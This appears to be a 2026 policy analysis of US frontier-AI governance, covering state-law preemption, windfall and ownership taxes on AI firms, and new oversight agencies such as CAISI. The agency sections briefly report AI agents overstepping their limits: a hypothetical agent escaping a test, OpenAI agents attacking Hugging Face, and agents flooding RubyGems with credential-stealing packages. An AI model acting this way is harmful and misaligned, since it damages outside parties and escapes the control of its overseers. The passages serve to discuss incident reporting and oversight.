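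Public opinion helped opponents of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The moratorium conflicted with that view because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

However, the coalition has succeeded only in stopping Congress from overriding state laws. It did not save SB 1047 or the strictest parts of the RAISE Act.

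### The case for one national rulebook

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for California and another for Texas. In practice, the strictest large state may set the rule for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. Different deadlines, definitions and report formats also add legal costs. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

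Even some supporters of state laws accept part of this argument. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while saying that it would prefer a federal law. California has resisted federal limits on state AI laws, but SB 53 prevents the state's cities and counties from adopting their own new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, which avoids a local patchwork.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, because Wagener assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws and become more productive.

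That is a large assumption. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for every dollar the economy produces, so raising $561 billion more would take about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade. State AI laws would have to be holding back that much, which is close to 1 percent of the country's total output. If they slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, most of the saving would shrink by about half.

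The estimate is also of little use for judging frontier safety laws, because it covers state AI laws in general, of which legislators enacted 131 in 2025, by CCIA's count. SB 53 applies to perhaps five to eight companies and does not regulate how hospitals or banks use AI. Frontier laws are also fewer and more alike than the phrase "fifty different laws" implies, because three states have them and New York copied much of its text from California. Hendrix notes that lawyers recognized these state laws in the House draft's provisions, which suggests that the states have been writing a first version of the federal rules.

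### The trade: federal safety rules for preemption

In autumn 2025 the policy analysts Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to quickly make a deal in which advocates accepted broad preemption and industry accepted federal rules for frontier AI. Leicht expected concerns about children and jobs to draw attention away from catastrophic risk as more voters noticed AI, and he thought the industry's super PACs would weaken the advocates further. On this view, the longer advocates waited, the more they would have to concede for a federal law.

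Shakeel Hashim rejected the deal in the Transformer article. He doubted that super PAC money had swung many elections, and he saw no way for preemption to get 60 Senate votes when it had failed to get 50. He also thought that safety advocates would need their allies again, and that those allies would have little reason to help if the advocates had traded away state laws on children and workers to get rules on catastrophic risk. He proposed a smaller deal in which Congress would require transparency, and perhaps testing, and would override state laws only on those subjects.

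The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 came close to Hashim's version, and the November rewrite is more favorable to the states than he had asked for. Waiting therefore seems to have improved the terms, although it has not yet produced a law, and much of the improvement came from an election whose outcome nobody could count on in 2025.

Some advocates reject even the narrow exchange. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the June draft, arguing that state lawmakers have been the backstop for technology policy for two decades while Congress stalled. The AFL-CIO opposes any preemption of state power over how companies develop and use AI. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

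A ban on state laws could also outlast effective federal rules. Federal rules need officials to enforce them and Congress to fund the work, while the ban stays in effect even if nobody in Washington acts. The June draft partly addressed this by making the audits and the freeze expire together after three years, but a later Congress could renew the freeze alone. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company that officials exempted by raising the thresholds could also have escaped new state rules, because the ban on them would have remained. A federal floor removes most of that danger, since strict state laws stay in force whatever happens in Washington. But it also leaves developers subject to the state laws they wanted to escape, so they have much less reason to accept federal audits.

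## Windfall taxes and public ownership stakes

Taxes on exceptional AI profits are still proposals in the United States, and many of the companies that would pay them are not yet profitable. This makes it harder to decide what to tax, but it also means owners have less to lose by agreeing early. One of the first detailed plans therefore asked companies for a promise instead of a tax.

### A promise to share future profits

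*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI developers sign a binding pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits. A company would sign before it had a serious chance of earning such profits.

The pledge works like an income tax whose brackets are percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product. It owes 1 percent of its profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of its profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything higher.

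O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, or just under 10 percent of its profit. If world product is $120 trillion, a company that earns $200 billion owes $800 million, or 0.4 percent of its profit.

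A pledge to share windfall profits costs a company less when those profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the pledge's present cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They argued that directors could therefore sign legally, since US courts judge a corporate gift by what it seemed likely to cost at the time. But the cost rises as AI succeeds and the windfall becomes more likely. At a 20 percent chance, the same calculation gives about $13 billion, and shareholders would have much better grounds to object.

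O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall than their proposed pledge. But the pledge needed the consent of only a few companies, while a tax needs a political majority, and the pledged money could also reach people in other countries. They worried that companies would use loopholes or accounting tricks to avoid paying. They also left open who would distribute the money, so no group would have a particular reason to hold a company to its promise.

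### Taxing stock, sales or electricity

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a tax on ownership, on June 18, 2026. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would reach chip makers and cloud companies as well as model developers.

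Under Sanders's proposal, each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. If the company later gave its employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the Treasury 10 million more. Sanders explained in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that he chose stock because it is far more valuable than profits. A profits tax would also raise nothing from a company that loses money. A company that mixes AI with other business, as Google does, would have to separate the two within 90 days.

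A new seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put representatives on company boards. Those representatives could place worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's finances. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. But the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would write the lists from which the president chose all seven, so a party that controlled both chambers could decide which of its opponents were eligible.

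Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has proposed taxing AI companies' sales. These companies usually charge customers by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model processes. Casar's bill, introduced in August with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, would take 2 percent of the value of a company's tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that using both measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

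Suppose a company earns $10 billion from AI and its tokens are worth $9 billion. It would pay 3 percent of its revenue, or $300 million, because that is more than 2 percent of its token value, or $180 million. The token rule would apply only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times the revenue.

Both rates would rise when unemployment passed 5 percent. Greg Casar's House office says the money would create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care, through grants to states, cities, unions, schools and nonprofits. The tax would stay low if the worst predictions about jobs never came true, which partly addresses critics such as Alex Muresianu of the center-right Tax Foundation, who told Roll Call that those predictions "haven't really materialized."

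Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed a tax on data centers' energy use and a wealth tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon later introduced a bill to charge data centers above 1 megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

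At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center running all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and pay about $8.8 million. The frontier AI data center in the Carnegie Endowment's model would earn that in under two days. Electricity use is easy to measure because meters already record it, but the tax would also fall on data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

### OpenAI's wealth fund

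In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. On its page about the paper, OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." According to a passage that Futurism quotes, the fund would hold a mix of long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The Decoder notes that OpenAI left the financing for policymakers and companies to work out.

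Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) recounts July reports that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and had suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes the shares as a donation of between 1 and 5 percent. Like the Windfall Clause, this plan relies on companies' consent, but companies would hand over shares now, before knowing how large their profits will be.

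### What each person would receive

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices and could pay out 5 percent a year. The table divides the payout among 340 million people. For Altman's plan, it uses the $800 billion that Hill and Menke calculated in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* as the value of 5 percent stakes in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

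| Fund | Value | 5 percent of it | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, at his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | About $1,030 |
| Sanders's fund, if share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | About $515 |
| Altman's 5 percent stakes | $800 billion | $40 billion | About $118 |

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if AI turned out to be a bubble. He is right about the Treasury, which would pay nothing for the shares. But if the bubble burst, a family of four that had come to rely on about $4,100 a year would receive about $2,060. Shares can lose value quickly. The government's stake in Intel, for example, was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026 before a sell-off cut it to roughly $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

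The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value in that year alone, so payments would follow share prices closely. If it used the average of the past five years, the payment in the first full year after prices halved would be about $930 instead of $515. Payments would keep falling if prices stayed low, but people would have time to adjust.

Finding the cash is harder. Sanders expects it to come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the government to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. The $7 trillion estimate may also be too high, because investors would probably pay less for shares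 in a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

Altman's fund is smaller. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose 10 percent annually, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Hill and Menke object that he designed the fund to run out. They want a permanent one like Norway's, which holds $2.2 trillion for a country with less than 2 percent of America's population.

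### A coalition that crosses party lines

President Trump likes the idea of a public share almost as much as Sanders does. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in the industry. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. By October 2026, Trump's administration had nonetheless announced 43 deals with other companies involving stock or rights to buy it. When TIME asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

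Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers taxes. He has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains could fund a universal basic income. In January 2026 he warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of such taxes, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." Sanders's bill lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk as supporters of sharing AI's wealth, but it quotes none of them endorsing a 50 percent stake. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, neither answered.

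Republican Senator Josh Hawley told Chalfant (2026), in *Government stakes in AI*, that he did not want "big government owning Big Tech" but was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund, another name for a public wealth fund. He called the push to tax AI companies "not bad." It is unclear from these comments whether he could vote for Sanders's fund, which would own half of Big Tech's AI businesses. A fund with small, non-voting stakes would suit him better.

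Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, worries that government ownership would hurt competition. If the government owned part of one or two companies and a better one came along, he says, it would be "tied in" to the wrong ones. This is a good argument against Trump's separate deals but a weaker one against the proposals from Sanders and Altman, which would both give the government shares in all the leading companies. Rounds also opposes taxing AI because he thinks it would slow American development and help China.

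Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, said that a government that owns part of a company has a "built-in conflict of interest" when it considers a rule that might reduce the company's profits. This objection becomes stronger as the stake grows. If a safety rule lowered share prices by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103. Supporters of the rule would have to explain this to the same voters who now favor regulating AI. The commission's duty to promote public safety would not remove the problem, because the payments would still fall.

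### Rate, control and collection

Agreement on a public share lasts only while the details stay vague. Altman and Sanders remained far apart on the size of the stake when they met, people in the room told the Associated Press. Sanders dismisses 5 percent as a way to "buy off the public." Verasight's poll on the stock transfer gives him some support, but Altman can hardly recommend that his investors give up half the company.

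A compromise on the rate would not settle who controls the companies. Sanders wants the public to be able to block decisions that could cause widespread job losses. In the Intel deal, the government took 9.9 percent of the company but no board seats. Trump could give Americans a check without giving them any say over AI, which would probably satisfy OpenAI too.

They also disagree about who should collect the money. Sanders and Casar would have the Treasury collect it under a law that treats every large company alike. Altman would rely on donations, and Trump on deals that officials negotiate with one company at a time. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that the government's portfolio has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer." Officials can make deals quickly because they do not have to wait for Congress, but a later president may sell the shares as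 easily as Trump acquired them. A tax would last longer, and Democrats could pass one through budget reconciliation, though they would need Trump's signature until January 2029.

Smaller taxes may more easily attract moderates such as Foushee, who co-sponsored Casar's token tax and whom Public First had backed against a progressive challenger.

### The oil windfall tax

Congress enacted the oil windfall tax in 1980 as part of a bargain. President Carter wanted to lift price controls on domestic oil, and many legislators feared that oil companies would collect huge unearned profits. Carter suggested spending the tax revenue on mass transit, alternative energy and help with oil prices for poor families, according to Tax Notes' *The Windfall Profit Tax* (2005).

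The 1980 crude oil windfall profit tax gained organized opponents faster than defenders. Gelb's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act* (1981) reports that people who owed the tax began seeking changes or repeal soon after it passed. They included small owners of oil properties, many of modest means, who objected to paying the same rates as large companies. By 1984 about a million people, businesses and institutions counted as producers. Carter's intended beneficiaries had much less to defend, because nobody had guaranteed them the money. In *IRS' Administration of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980* (1984), GAO, Congress's auditor, had to tell the Treasury to put the revenue into the account the law had set up for it.

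The crude oil windfall profit tax survived for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, although he had campaigned for its repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* attributes this partly to the revenue it raised. The tax brought in nearly $55 billion between 1981 and 1983, when the government was running large deficits. Congress weakened it in 1981 by cutting the rate on newly discovered oil and exempting small wells run by independent producers.

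Then oil prices fell, while the base price above which the tax applied rose with inflation. In 1980 oil sold for about $32 a barrel and the base price for most older oil was $12.81, so a large company owed 70 percent of the difference, or about $13.70 a barrel. In 1988 oil sold for about $13 and the base price had risen to $19.54, so the company owed nothing.

Revenue from the US windfall profit tax on crude oil fell from $22 billion in 1982 to $15 million in 1987, but companies still had to file the paperwork. The tax raised $80 billion over its life, compared with a forecast of $393 billion. After lost income tax and other offsets, the net gain was about $38 billion. The Senate voted 58 to 40 for repeal in 1987, and Congress completed it the next year as part of a trade bill. The main reason to keep the tax had been the money it raised for the federal budget, and the Congressional Research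 Service doubts that Congress would have repealed it if it had still been raising significant revenue.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska gave voters a reason to defend its windfall revenue by paying them part of it. The state set up the Permanent Fund with oil money in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. This is a clear case of policy feedback, since hundreds of thousands of people know how much they would lose if the dividend ended.

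A formula in state law set Alaska's dividend until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of it during a severe budget shortage (Must Read Alaska, *Politicized?*). Legislators have chosen the amount ever since. The formula is still in the statute, but the state's supreme court held that legislators need not follow it and that the dividend must compete with other programs for money (Alaska Senate, *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law*). In 2017 the formula would have produced about $2,350 a person (Alaska Public Media, *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half*, 2017). In 2025 the governor proposed $3,900 under the formula, but residents received $1,000, one of the lowest payments in 20 years (Fortune, 2025).

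Opposition to a larger Alaska dividend comes mostly from people who need the same money for other purposes. The fund now pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations in an ordinary year, as Chilkat Valley News reports, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and health care. Party positions are the reverse of those in Washington. News From The States' *Alaska House passes draft operating budget* (2026) describes an all-Republican minority that argued for the full formula dividend and a multiparty majority that preferred to fund state services. One legislator who supported the full payment called it "the people's money" (Juneau Independent).

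Recipients have the most influence when elections are near. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. Residents each received $3,284 in 2022, an election year, and $1,312 the year after. The dividend has lasted more than four decades, but it is much weaker, and officials no longer apply the formula for setting it.

Sanders's bill would repeat the weakness of this arrangement, because Congress would have to approve any payout every year. The bill cites Alaska's shrinking dividends as one reason for a national fund, but it only authorizes Congress to pay out 5 percent each year. Congress could also spend that money on health care, education or housing instead of checks. Social Security benefits, by contrast, go out without a yearly vote.

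### How AI companies differ

Alaska's largest oil field lay under state land, so the state did not have to take the oil from anyone. Sanders bases his claim that AI belongs to the public on the books, art and conversations that companies used to train their models. Many voters may agree, but shareholders legally own the companies and would lose half of their stake. They would fight the transfer in court as well as in Congress.

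Although oil fields cannot move, the US windfall tax reduced domestic production by an estimated 1.2 to 4.8 percent between 1980 and 1986, and imports replaced the lost output. AI developers are more mobile, which is why Sanders's bill would treat some companies that reorganize abroad as still American. But their data centers cannot move, and few developers would want to give up American customers, so Rounds's fear that AI would go elsewhere probably applies more to new investment than to existing companies.

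Officials struggled to administer the windfall tax on oil even though they could look up the price of a barrel. A private AI company has no daily share price, so the Treasury would have to estimate the fund's value from recent share sales or appraisals. Measuring tokens poses a similar problem because the companies define what counts as one.

Alaska invested oil income in a broad portfolio, so its fund can keep growing when oil does badly. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. OpenAI's proposed fund is closer to Alaska's on this point because it would also invest in other businesses.

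An advantage of the stock tax over the oil tax is that the government would collect most of it at the start. If AI profits disappeared, the public would still own the shares, and companies would have little continuing paperwork to complain about. Repeal would mean returning shares that people already thought of as theirs, and once a few payments had gone out, repeal would cost a family of four about $4,100 a year. Opponents would therefore do better to repeal the tax before the first checks went out, or to leave the fund in place and persuade Congress to spend its income on something else.

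## New agencies for frontier AI

The fourth instrument is a new agency. Its officials can do things that a rule alone cannot, and some companies and politicians do not want those things done.

### What an agency adds to a rule

Suppose a law requires developers to report any AI agent that escapes from a test, and a report says one escaped through a badly configured server. Without an agency, a clerk files the report, but an agency with 40 engineers can ask for the server's logs, recognize the same mistake from another company's report eight months earlier, and warn other developers. Its records also help officials judge new models, since they can measure progress more reliably if they tested the previous model the same way.

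An agency also employs people who would lose their jobs if Congress closed it, so they look for allies and argue for its budget every year. In Olson's terms, they are a small group with large individual stakes, unlike the public that benefits from their work.

Developers have reasons to resist a new office. They know far more about their models than the government does, and an office with good engineers reduces that advantage. An office that only tests models now may also gain the power to block them later. But an office without that power can suit developers, who get expert testing at public expense. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Presidents may dislike an office whose findings could contradict their policies, and congressional committees may dislike one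 that answers to a different committee.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Congress did not pass a law to create it. The institute wrote guidance on testing, and developers let it examine their models under voluntary agreements.

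President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the institute kept working. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

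The names changed more than the work did.

| Part of the office | What survived | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Technical experts from the Biden years, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety | Three different leaders in 2026, and other departures |
| Budget | $10 million a year since fiscal 2024 | A separate $10 million loan, spread over two years |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary testing with developers | Officials renegotiated the terms and added new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
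| Mission | Testing for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks | More emphasis on adoption of American AI and competition with China |
| Publications | Guidance on how to test models | The administration stopped reports on individual models in June 2026 |

The budget figure comes from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and the testing agreements from CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed spreading AI through the US economy first among CAISI's five focus areas. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* adds the diplomatic task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task that would have been odd for a safety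 institute.

The office went through more disruption in 2026 than during the change of administration. In April the White House removed the office's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials had realized that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, leaving NIST's director to run the office as well.

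CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models days before the Commerce Department shut them down in June, but no law required anyone involved in the decision to consider its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

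The halt on publication is narrower than some accounts suggest. The office's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so the halt either began after that assessment or does not cover every model. In December NIST was taking public comments on the office's draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. The halt mostly affects test results on individual models, the publications most likely to embarrass a developer or an administration.

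The Associated Press also reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement threatens the center's independence, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

One explanation for the difference between the two years is that CAISI mattered little to the White House in 2025. By mid-2026, its test results could affect whether a company was allowed to sell its best product. If this explanation is right, the lack of a statute did little harm until the office's work became important, when its independence was most valuable.

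### The British and European offices

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in the same month that the United States founded its own, also without a statute. The Conservative government that created it lost power in July 2024. Labour kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The British institute has become much stronger than CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts its funding at eight times CAISI's, mainly because it leaves the loan out of CAISI's budget and Transformer includes it. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

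The British case suggests that an office can survive a change of party without a law establishing it if both parties want it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a new government is hostile to the office. The institute also has no power to make developers cooperate, so companies could stop giving it access.

The European Union's AI Office can make demands of companies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which is the only enforcer of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A new Commission could reorganize the office's staff but could not cancel its powers without the agreement of the EU's legislators, who have already amended the act once.

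Even a statute like the EU AI Act leaves gaps in what companies must report. OpenAI reported its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act defines a "serious incident" by harms such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and damage to property, and that "property" seems to mean physical things. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the act covers models that a developer uses only internally, which include the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

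### Writing CAISI into law

The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was the most generous proposal for CAISI. A section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes funding of $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. CAISI would also have licensed the auditors.

The House Science Committee then unanimously approved a much smaller version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year, a fifth of the earlier figure. At $300,000 a year per engineer, including equipment, that would pay for about 66 people, compared with 333 under the June draft. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both proposals, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered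 an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He explained that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources say a procedural rule kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators.

Either sum would be an authorization, which permits Congress to spend money but does not provide it. Appropriators could still give CAISI $10 million.

The committee's bill would correct some of what went wrong in 2026. It would prevent a president from abolishing the center by order, give the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy, and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. It would also let the center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, which would help with recruitment, although leading developers can pay far more.

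Other clauses would keep the office weak. The director would decide whether to publish any assessment, so another halt like June's would be legal. The office could not make or enforce rules. Neither the federal government nor a state could use information that a developer gave the center to regulate that developer's related activities. If the center learned from a developer's files that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator would have to prove it from other evidence. These limits fit Moe's argument that an agency's opponents help shape its design, though supporters may also want confidentiality so that developers will cooperate.

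The whole section would expire five years after it became law. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, it would have ended in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money.

### A new department or the existing ones

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a much stronger, cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) calls it the Department of Artificial Intelligence and reports that advanced systems would need its approval before deployment. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, which was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

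The bill would pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers, who would usually have an incentive to delay a regulator, would therefore want this one to open quickly, and a president who refused to staff it would prolong the pause. Pressure to end the pause could also lead the agency to write weak rules in a hurry, or lead Congress to lift the pause without any rules in place.

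Cabinet rank brings prominence but little independence, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative column, warns that such an agency could become politicized. The June shutdown makes that a reasonable worry for people on the left as well. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who built on the Sanders-Casar proposal, wants an independent AI safety agency instead.

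The White House opposes a broad new AI regulator and has divided the work among existing offices. The National Security Agency decides which models the June order covers, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend policy, though he may extend it. Existing agencies can start work at once and already employ security experts. But each has other primary duties, and a temporary group has no permanent staff to retain what it learns.

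The administration does not oppose CAISI itself. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told the House Science Committee that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also wants to build on an existing agency and have NIST lead the testing of AI models.

### How committees protect their territory

After Democrats won the House in November 2026, they had to decide which members would write AI law. One option was a select panel, a special committee that party leaders create for a single subject. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, had declined to rule one out. By late November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had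 backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not taken a position.

Jurisdiction lets a committee's leaders call witnesses, write bills and question the agencies they oversee. A select panel would take some of the attention this brings them, even if it could not write legislation. Opponents also have a practical argument, because the Science Committee already oversees NIST and has agreed on a CAISI bill, while a new panel would need months to hire staff. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the Science Committee, told FedScoop that AI would be one of her priorities (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

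These boundaries have already affected the design of an AI agency. Saxena reports that sponsors split up the June draft because, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bill about CAISI went to the Science Committee, and the FRONTIER Act, which makes a new under secretary responsible for licensing verifiers, went to Energy and Commerce. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, CAISI would have the testers, but the under secretary would have the licensing authority. The June draft had given both testing and licensing to CAISI.

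Other factors also spread powers over frontier AI across the government. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. More than two dozen members joined a House caucus on AI safety in November without a reported fight, probably because a caucus is voluntary and takes no bills away from any committee.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

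Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain science and technology to its members. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it. The office published hundreds of studies on subjects from nuclear waste to health care, most of them requested by committee chairs.

The balanced board kept either party from controlling the office, but some members of Congress still disliked its findings. In the 1980s the office angered some conservatives by expressing doubt that President Reagan's planned missile defenses would work. Other critics complained that its studies took too long to help with legislation.

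Republicans took control of both houses in January 1995 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Congress's budget for itself, and closing it let members claim they had abolished an entire agency. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, persuaded the House to keep a smaller version, but the final spending law funded only the closure. The office shut that September.

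Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists, but it has no staff or money. House appropriators tried to revive it with $6 million in 2019 and failed. A statute like the one proposed for CAISI would therefore give the agency little protection against a majority willing to stop funding it.

The office's main clients were the committee chairs who ordered its studies, and they lost their positions after the 1994 election. No industry or group of voters relied on its reports. Its last budget was worth over $40 million in today's money, more than four times CAISI's yearly appropriation, so CAISI would be an even smaller target for a hostile Congress. CAISI has one advantage over the office, because developers and security agencies use its work.

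### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, an arrangement meant to keep it out of yearly budget fights. The Supreme Court upheld this in 2024, but the next year Congress lowered the maximum the bureau could request from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

The president used a gap in the law. The Federal Reserve pays the bureau only what its director requests, and Russell Vought, the acting director, stopped requesting money. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel offered a legal justification for this. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the office interpreted as profits. The Federal Reserve was then running a loss, so under this interpretation the bureau had nothing to draw.

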